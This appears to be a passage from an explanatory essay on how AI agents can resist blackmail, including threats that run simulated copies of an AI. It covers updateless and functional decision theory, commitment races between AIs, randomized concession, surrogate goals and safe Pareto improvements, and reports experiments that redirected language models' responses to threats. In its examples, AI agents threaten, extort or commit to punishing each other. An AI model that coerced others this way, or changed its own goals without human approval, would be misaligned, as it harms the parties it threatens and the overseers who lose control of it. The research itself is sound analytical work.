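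Suppose the AI with the reserve is a causal agent that rewrites itself on Monday. If the stranger predicts its behavior from a copy made on Tuesday, his prediction depends on the new rule, so the AI will refuse him. If he predicts from a copy made on Sunday, nothing the AI does on Monday can affect his prediction, so the rewritten AI will pay him. He can work this out from the Sunday copy.

Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail is designed to exploit this. The researcher has the AI's original source code. After the theft, but before the researcher decides about the virus, the AI gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it can't pay. The researcher has to predict from the old code whether it will. A causal agent doesn't rewrite itself, because it regards the instance the researcher is reasoning about as separate from itself. If that instance would bind itself, the AI is safe whatever it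 does. If not, the virus is coming and the AI will want to be free to pay. It might even spend $49 million to prevent the rewrite, since it expects to save $50 million by paying the researcher.

If the researcher predicts what the AI will do by running its old code, a causal agent that can't rule out being that predictive copy has a reason to bind itself. Retro Blackmail works against a causal agent that is sure it isn't the copy.

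### Refusing without an act of binding

An agent using updateless decision theory avoids the problem by choosing a policy before considering what it has observed, then following that policy. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the policy "pay if the virus is out" loses $100 million, while "refuse if the virus is out" loses nothing, because the researcher then never releases the virus. The agent therefore picks the second policy, and if it does see the virus, it refuses to pay.

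Soares and Fallenstein point out that choosing among policies isn't enough for Retro Blackmail. An agent can still judge each policy by what it would cause, and its policy has no effect on the code the researcher already has. The agent also has to treat its choice as determining what its algorithm outputs everywhere, including in the researcher's prediction. It then expects that if it binds itself, the instance the researcher is reasoning about will too, so it makes the commitment.

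*Functional decision theory* uses the same idea. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes it as a generalization of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. An agent that follows this theory and gets the stranger's message considers what would happen if its decision procedure answered "refuse". The stranger would have predicted that answer and left the AI alone, so the agent refuses.

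*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls this "costless commitment". In its example, a driver will take a stranded traveller out of the desert to town if he thinks she will pay him on arrival. A traveller who follows causal decision theory wants to make a binding promise, because she knows she won't want to pay once she is in town. A traveller who follows functional decision theory pays, so a driver who can predict her will take her without a promise. The method works better when others can predict the agent more accurately.

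Neither theory requires the agent to refuse regardless of the losses. Suppose there are 600 hostages and agents that refuse still receive threats with probability 0.01. The agent then loses 1,200 on average if it refuses and 500 if it gives in, so an updateless AI that counts its copies' losses will give in.

The theories also lack a settled account of what would be true if an algorithm gave an output that it doesn't give. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that nobody had satisfactorily formalized such suppositions. Schwarz makes a similar complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory*. If it is mathematically false that the algorithm outputs "pay", then by ordinary mathematical reasoning anything follows from supposing that it does.

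### Evidential agents

An evidential decision theorist can pay even when the threatener has no power to harm it. In Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail, an AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the AI would pay $100 million on receiving a certain message. The researcher sends the message if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI wouldn't pay. The message explains all this and asks for the money.

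After reading the message, an evidential agent reasons that there is no scandal if it pays and there is one if it refuses. So it pays the $100 million, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. An agent with this policy gets the message 99.6% of the time and loses about $100.2 million on average, including the occasional scandal. An agent that refuses loses $0.6 million on average. Causal agents also refuse, because the scandal doesn't depend on what they do.

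An evidential agent that understood the scheme beforehand would want to bind itself to refuse. It should also do better than a causal agent in Retro Blackmail, as long as it doesn't yet know whether the virus is out, because deciding to bind itself is good evidence that the researcher will predict this. But it may not see a reason to pay for the commitment unless it realizes that it would otherwise give in.

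The table shows what each kind of agent does, assuming it hasn't bound itself before the case begins.

| Agent | Evidential Blackmail | Counterfactual Blackmail | Retro Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Pays | Pays | Binds itself to refuse |
| Causal | Refuses | Pays | Declines to bind itself, and pays |
| Causal, but choosing a policy | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| Updateless or functional | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

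### Whether refusing is rational once the threat has arrived

Schwarz thinks a functional agent makes a serious mistake if it refuses to pay after the blackmail has begun. Suppose a secret would ruin you, and you can keep it quiet by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting people but can make mistakes, and you know you will never be in this position again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. People who refuse may seldom get blackmailed, but you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

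One answer to Schwarz's objection is that the agent may not be the one the blackmailer is threatening. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an agent choosing a policy acts as if it couldn't tell whether it was seeing the virus or was only part of the blackmailer's prediction. The agent may really be unable to tell if the blackmailer predicts its choice by running copies of it, but if he has only read its code, the objection still stands.

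The disagreement is partly about what it means for an agent to do well. Among agents already facing a threat, those that pay do better, but those that refuse may do better over a lifetime because they face fewer threats. Schwarz accepts that an engineer building an agent should consider its whole life, but he doesn't think this makes refusing rational once the threat has been made.

He prefers to change what the agent wants. An agent that follows causal decision theory but has enough pride, or a strong enough wish for revenge, would rather suffer along with the blackmailer than submit. It therefore refuses without needing a special decision theory, and blackmailers who know this leave it alone.

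Suppose the AI with the reserve feels a loss of g whenever it gives in to a threat. Its copies have the same pride, so it feels this loss whichever instance it is. With n hostages, refusing is better if

g > (200n − 1,000)/(n + 1).

With six hostages, g has to be above about 29. With 600, it has to be above about 198, and it never has to be more than 200 for any number of hostages. Pride works better here than a court's fine because every copy feels it, while the fine affects only the original. The stranger can still overcome pride by threatening each copy with a greater loss.

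### What a commitment has to specify

In the 2010 discussion of Nelson's plan, one participant agreed that deterrence would fail if every AI ignored all threats and if the plan's simulations counted as threats, but doubted both assumptions and asked for a concrete definition of "threat". An AI that commits to ignoring threats needs such a definition, because it will have to judge messages from people who are trying to get around the commitment.

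A natural rule is to refuse any demand backed by harm the sender would otherwise have no reason to cause. This covers the stranger's message but not a data centre that cuts off customers who don't pay their bills, because electricity costs the data centre money and it would cut off even a customer who couldn't respond. The AI can therefore pay an overdue fee without breaking the rule.

The stranger might try to get round the rule by hurting the copies first and then offering to stop for 1,000. A commenter on Armstrong's story about the boxed AI considered a similar case, where an AI creates a billion beings, starts torturing them, and offers to stop in return for something. The commenter said that both sides gain from the deal if the AI started because it enjoys torture, but that one should refuse if it started in order to get something for stopping. Another commenter agreed, but added that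 the AI might have made itself enjoy torture long ago so that it would have something to sell. The rule therefore has to cover harm that someone set up earlier for this purpose, though the AI following the rule will often be unable to find out why the harm began.

The commitment must also leave the agent free to accept genuine offers. Someone who can make 1,000 paperclips and offers to make 100 for a paperclip maximiser could describe the same proposal as a threat to withhold 900. One participant in that discussion suggested comparing a proposal with what would happen if each side went about its own business without trying to influence the other, but wasn't sure this could be defined rigorously. By that standard, the 100 paperclips are an offer.

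Ignoring every message about simulations would be simpler, but the AI would then miss deals like Matolcsi's, from which it can expect to gain. Some messages also contain both a threat and an offer. Suppose the stranger offers useful work in exchange for the 1,000 and also threatens six hostages. The AI can ignore the threat and accept the offer if the work is worth more than 1,000 to it.

The commitment has to cover everything the stranger might demand, including a smaller payment, information, or that the AI cancel the commitment itself. If it covers only payments, he can demand that the AI cancel it and then ask for the money.

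Finally, the commitment has to apply to every instance that reads the message, even though letting copies give in may seem kinder, since a copy's payment costs nothing and saves it from harm. If the rule lets an instance pay when it is probably a copy, all seven instances will pay, including the original. The rule should therefore depend on what the message contains, not on which instance is reading it.

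The AI's later versions also need the rule, as does any subagent that can make payments. Older versions matter even if they can't access the money, because if the stranger tests an old backup that lacks the rule, he will conclude that the AI pays and will create his hostages. So the AI should either destroy such backups or tell possible threateners that its current program is different and let them check.

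## Where such commitments fail, and what can replace them

A rule against giving in to threats protects an AI only if the threatener would leave it alone once he knew about the rule. Some threateners never check whether the AI has such a rule, and others have reasons to go ahead anyway.

### Threateners who don't respond to the policy

Suppose the stranger sends the same message to 1,000 AIs without checking any of them, and runs six hostage copies of each. At 30 per AI, this costs him 30,000. If 5% of the AIs pay, he collects 50,000. The other 950 each lose 1,200 through their copies, although they did nothing to attract the threat. Ransomware criminals, who lock victims' files until they pay, are in much the same position, because they often can't tell beforehand who will pay.

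A single AI can't deter this sender, and with six hostages it loses less by paying. But he makes a loss if fewer than 3% of the AIs pay, so refusing works if enough of them do it. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes defences of this kind as a public good. Most agents would gain if extortion stopped being profitable, but each would prefer that the others take the losses from refusing. AIs that run the same program can avoid this problem because they all answer alike. If 40 of the 50 payers share a program, they can refuse together, which leaves the sender with 10 payments and a loss of 20,000. Each of the 40 loses 200 more than if it had paid, but the sender has little reason to try again.

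Baumann also suggests preparations that don't rely on the threatener reading anyone's policy. Potential victims can promise to help each other punish threateners. They can also hold their wealth in a form that threateners can't use, such as knowledge instead of money, so that threateners would have no reason to make hostages.

A stranger who does check may still get it wrong. Any AI could claim to refuse, so one that really does may not be believed, and its copies would then suffer for a commitment that deterred nobody. The AI can reduce this risk by keeping the rule short and putting it where anyone who reads the program will find it. With hundreds of hostages, though, even rare mistakes can cause more harm than the rule prevents.

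Other threateners value the harm itself. Suppose the stranger enjoys hurting six copies as much as he would enjoy receiving 20. The hostages still cost him 30, but he gets enjoyment worth 20 if the AI refuses, so he needs only about a 1% chance of payment instead of 3%. If he values the enjoyment at more than 30, he will make the hostages even when he is certain that nobody will pay.

In that last case, he isn't really making a threat, and paying him to stop would be a trade. As already mentioned, the risk is that others would acquire the same taste so that they could be paid to stop. If the AI won't pay, its only defence is to prevent him from getting its program.

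### Commitments that are too broad

A borrower who refuses on principle to pay the mortgage will lose the house, and an AI that treated an overdue electricity bill as a threat would have its power cut off. Both could avoid this mistake by refusing only demands backed by harm that the sender has no other reason to cause.

Even under that rule, an AI would refuse some demands that it should probably obey. For example, some laws punish people who fail to help in an emergency. As Baumann points out, this is technically extortion if the person would never have helped otherwise. The AI's designers could make an exception for institutions that benefit most people, such as the courts. But the AI would then have to judge which institutions qualify, and the stranger could pretend to represent one.

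An AI could also keep the right to revise its commitment if it discovers a possibility it had never considered. It would then do what its earlier self would have chosen with that possibility in mind. This would help with honest oversights, but the stranger would try to present his demand as such a discovery. The AI could instead wait to commit until it knew enough to write a good rule, but waiting has a drawback too.

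### Commitment races

The stranger can bind himself too. He might start a program that will create six hostages and hurt any that refuse, whatever he later learns about the AI. After that, he has nothing left to decide, so the AI's rule can't influence him.

| | The stranger can still back out | The stranger has bound himself to threaten |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is free to pay | The outcome depends on whether the AI believes him | The AI pays 1,000 |
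| The AI has bound itself to refuse | He makes no threat | The copies lose 1,200 and he loses 30 |

Each side does best by binding itself while the other is still free to respond. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, one driver can win by throwing out his steering wheel where the other can see it. *The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 post by Daniel Kokotajlo, describes agents who face this incentive because they choose entirely by expected consequences and disregard how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless the damage to their reputation would be too great.

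The outcome depends on how much each party knew about the other when it made its commitment, not on who committed first. Suppose the AI studies the stranger before it decides on a rule, and finds that his program is already running. Refusing would now leave it worse off on average than giving in, so it gives in. If it had committed to refusing without studying him, and he had studied it before starting his program, he would have seen that he had nothing to gain. Each party therefore wants to stay ignorant of the other while the other learns about it. Thinking for longer can be a disadvantage, because the AI may discover something that makes it give in.

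Being good at prediction can be a disadvantage for the same reason. Baumann mentions an argument that if only one party can predict the other, the party that can't has the advantage, because its opponent will notice any commitment it makes and adapt to it. He sees no obvious winner when both can read each other's programs. Prediction favoured the target in Kovařík and colleagues' model, but the simulator in that model always made his best reply to what he learned.

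If both parties bind themselves before learning about each other, they can end up with the harm that both wanted to avoid, even if neither is malicious. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullying, but they define it differently. One counts as bullying any demand beyond the *Nash bargaining solution*, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got.

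Standards of fairness can clash. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of energy, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two thirds of the most each could use. If A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, their claims add up to about 117, so each regards the other as a bully and is committed to fighting.

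Kokotajlo argues that even an advanced AI may not foresee this and choose a better commitment, because the race pushes agents to commit before they have learned enough to choose well, though they would all be better off if everyone waited. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but he thinks they could be more common among AIs, because an AI can make a lifelong commitment just by altering its code, and some AIs may have less reason than people to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

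One proposed remedy is a compulsory delay. Each party announces a commitment that doesn't bind it yet, and when the delay ends, it confirms or withdraws the commitment in light of what the others announced. A and B would have learned that their claims added up to 117 in time to change them. But the parties would have to accept this procedure before committing to anything else, and a stranger who has stolen an AI's program has no reason to accept it.

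The plan to commit before modelling anyone else comes from *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025). The author found the flaw in it and now thinks only that it might stop a small overlap between two commitments, like the 17 units here, from escalating to disaster.

### Whether updatelessness solves the problem

Yudkowsky and others think that a capable enough agent doesn't need to race to commit first. An updateless agent can still refuse after learning that the stranger has started his program, so it can study him for as long as it likes. If it was going to refuse anyway, the stranger should have foreseen that he would gain nothing by binding himself.

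Critics, including Martín Soto and Anthony DiGiovanni, accept that an updateless agent needn't fear information, but deny that this determines which policy it will choose. The best policy depends on the agent's prior beliefs, and two updateless agents with different priors may choose policies that conflict.

Suppose the stranger is certain that the AI refuses to pay anyone it could deter, and 90% confident that it pays anyone it can't. Threatening it regardless of its policy then gains him 870 on average (90% of 1,000, minus 30), while a threat he might drop gains him nothing. The AI expects to lose only 60 on average by refusing everyone, because it is 95% confident that strangers would then leave it alone. It also believes that if it paid people it couldn't deter, every stranger would make himself impossible to deter, and it would lose 1,000. Each follows the policy that looked best beforehand,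 so the stranger makes his threat, the AI refuses, and the copies lose 1,200.

Showing the stranger the AI's policy at this point doesn't help, because he chose not to let his actions depend on it. Threatening an agent he already knew would refuse would be irrational, but he made his choice when he expected a different response. The critics' main point is that the situation is symmetrical, so any reason the target has to ignore the threatener's commitments is also a reason for the threatener to ignore the target's.

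The defenders therefore need something that favours targets. They could point out that many potential targets have a common interest in refusing. However, when hostages are easy to create, the threatener loses less from a clash than the target does. Here the stranger would lose 30 and the AI 1,200, so he is better placed to hold out.

Some defenders expect superintelligences to be clever enough to find some way to agree. Soto replies that intelligence makes only some tasks easier. Making a program more intelligent helps it beat a human at the board game Go, but doesn't help it beat a copy of itself. Bargaining may be partly like playing against a copy, because a cleverer agent can also find cleverer ways to get a larger share.

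As a compromise, an agent could update on the results of its own reasoning but not on what it observes. Thinking would then never bring it into conflict with its own policy, though it might lose to opponents who committed before thinking. Soto also doubts that one can sharply separate reasoning from observing.

The question is open, but the critics' case seems stronger so far, because nobody has formalised this kind of decision theory in enough detail to derive the outcomes its defenders expect.

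### Giving in some of the time

An agent can pay with some probability instead of always or never paying. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder considers $5 fair and gets an offer of $4. Yudkowsky suggested, in a work of fiction, that the responder should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer, who gets $6 if the responder accepts, then averages just under $5, less than a fair offer would have earned. The responder still gets $4 most of the time.

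The same idea works for threats. If a threat costs 50 to make and success is worth 1,000, the target can give in with any probability below 5%. At 4%, the threatener collects 40 on average and loses 10. More generally, let k be the cost of making the threat, e the extra cost of carrying it out after a refusal, and g the gain if the target pays. Threats are unprofitable as long as the probability of giving in is below

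(k + e)/(g + e).

When Alice threatened to press her button, k was 0, e was $500 and g was $1,000, so Bob could pay her just under a third of the time. If she threatened him anyway and always pressed after a refusal, he would lose about $7,000 on average, compared with $10,000 if he always refused.

Hurting the hostages costs the stranger almost nothing extra, so the AI gains much less than Bob. If he threatens six hostages anyway, the AI loses 1,192 on average with a 4% chance of paying, compared with 1,200 if it always refuses. The AI also has to know how much a threat costs him. If it really costs 20, a 4% chance of collecting 1,000 earns him a profit on average.

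Because the AI may be a copy, it also needs a physical source of random numbers that the stranger can't reproduce. If it calculates them from the message, a predictive copy will get the same number as the original. The stranger can then reword his message until a copy pays, which takes about 25 attempts on average, and send that version. The AI also needs to commit in advance to the 4% chance of paying, or be updateless, since an AI that has read the message and believes there are six hostages would rather pay for certain.

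A well-known objection concerns an opponent whose behaviour is completely fixed, represented by a stone with "Threat" written on it. Advocates of giving in some of the time would treat the stone like any other threatener, because giving in to it more often would lead people to make their own behaviour just as fixed. But people always swerve to avoid a boulder rolling down a hill, since doing so doesn't make more boulders roll. A threatener therefore has a reason to look like part of nature, or to send a representative who has no authority to negotiate.

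The advocates reply that one should swerve for a boulder that ended up in the road naturally, but not for one that somebody put there to make people swerve. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the defence depend on knowing how the boulder got there. An AI that may be a copy can't rely on investigating, because in a simulation the stranger also creates the evidence. But he must show the copies what the original sees, so he can disguise his threat from them only as well as he can disguise it from the original.

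### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to accept that threats may happen and try to make them harmless. A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that designers give an agent so that people will threaten that goal instead of something the designers care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post.

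Suppose Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could have made his agent care just as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money. She can then threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to her and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing. Since Alice has no reason to prefer this harmless threat, Bob might also make the agent slightly less willing to give in to the threat of advertisements.

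For the AI with the reserve, the potential victim is a copy of the AI. Its designers might make it dislike receiving a page of zeros as much as losing 200. Every copy runs the same program and shares this dislike, so the give-in rule produces the same answer as before, and the AI still pays if there are six hostages. This added goal therefore doesn't protect the reserve. It helps only when the AI refuses, because the copies then get a page of zeros instead of the original harm.

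This is an improvement only if a copy that receives the zeros suffers less than it would have under the original threat. Otherwise, the designers have changed only the means of hurting it. If the AI merely acts as though the zeros mattered, the copies are unharmed, but the AI must not become bolder because it knows this, or the stranger will go back to the original threat.

A surrogate goal is most useful when a commitment to refuse has failed to deter someone. If the stranger has misread the AI's policy, or has committed himself to making a threat, he may target the surrogate goal and carry out the threat without hurting anyone. But the goal doesn't protect against someone who threatens everybody without reading their programs, or who wants the real harm for its own sake.

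### Experiments with language models

Threats between AI systems can leave both sides worse off. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, found that when language-model agents negotiated meeting times, those that made threats often got the slot they preferred but also often ended up with no deal.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* reports an attempt to give language models the surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, then checked and corrected them. In one, a fraudulent company tries to make a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory by threatening either to spend money on spreading rumours about him or to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers wanted a model to give in to the second threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to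 the first, and they estimated these rates by sampling 20 answers for each scenario.

They compared four methods:

- a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one
- training GPT-3.5 to respond to money-burning as it would to the ordinary threat
- a three-step procedure in which the model looked for a surrogate threat, rewrote it as an ordinary one, and answered the rewritten version, each in a separate conversation
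- the same procedure with a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

Training came closest to the original rates. The three-step procedure was almost as close, and the simple prompt was much further off. Models trained on their own earlier answers did better than models trained on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

The researchers also tested for side effects, using 1,216 scenarios in which the model could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by at most about 1–5%, depending on the model. Training changed them by about 9%. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5% when the models reasoned step by step, and by more than 10% when they answered immediately.

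In the three-step procedure, the conversation in which the model decides whether to give in contains only the ordinary threat, so information that the real threat is harmless can't make the model bolder. This works only if the earlier steps go well, and GPT-3.5 refused to do the rewriting so often that the researchers got usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

These results show that researchers can redirect a model's response to threats, but they are weaker evidence of how models respond by default. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats (such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas) as readily as to real ones, so the researchers rewrote their prompts to get behaviour varied enough to test. The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and the threats were against the user, not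 copies of the model.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of what Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as they would have been, whatever strategies they started with. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair. A and B could keep their incompatible claims to the energy and agree only to settle any clash in some less destructive way than fighting.

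However, making a fight less destructive can encourage larger demands. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units, and each can ask for 40 or 60. If both ask for 40, they split the remaining 20 and get 50 each. If one asks for 40 and the other for 60, each gets what it asked for. If both ask for 60, they fight, and each ends up with 10. An AI that thinks the other is equally likely to make either demand expects 45 from asking for 40 and 35 from asking for 60, so it asks for 40.

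Now suppose the AIs replace the fight with a peaceful settlement that gives them 40 each. Asking for 60 is now worth 50 on average, so both ask for 60 and get 40, instead of the 50 they would have got before. The settlement is an improvement only if both AIs keep making the demands they would have made if the fight were real. They might do this by leaving the choice of demand to a component that doesn't know about the settlement, much as the three-step procedure does.

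Finding such an improvement can also be hard. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied how hard it is to decide whether one exists in three kinds of bargaining situation. They found efficient methods for some cases, but others are NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

Earlier commitments can rule out safe Pareto improvements. For example, developers might reasonably forbid an AI from ever changing its goals without human approval, but this would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it couldn't reach anyone. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how researchers could test whether models behave or reason in ways that rule out these improvements.

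Such an agreement is harder to make when one party may be a copy. Suppose the stranger offers to replace the harm with a page of zeros, and the AI wants proof that he will keep his word. If the AI is a hostage copy, he controls everything it sees, including the proof. If he couldn't fake the proof inside a simulation, an AI that saw it would know it was the original and could ignore the threat. A surrogate goal already built in by the AI's designers avoids this problem, because only the stranger has to check anything, and he has the program.
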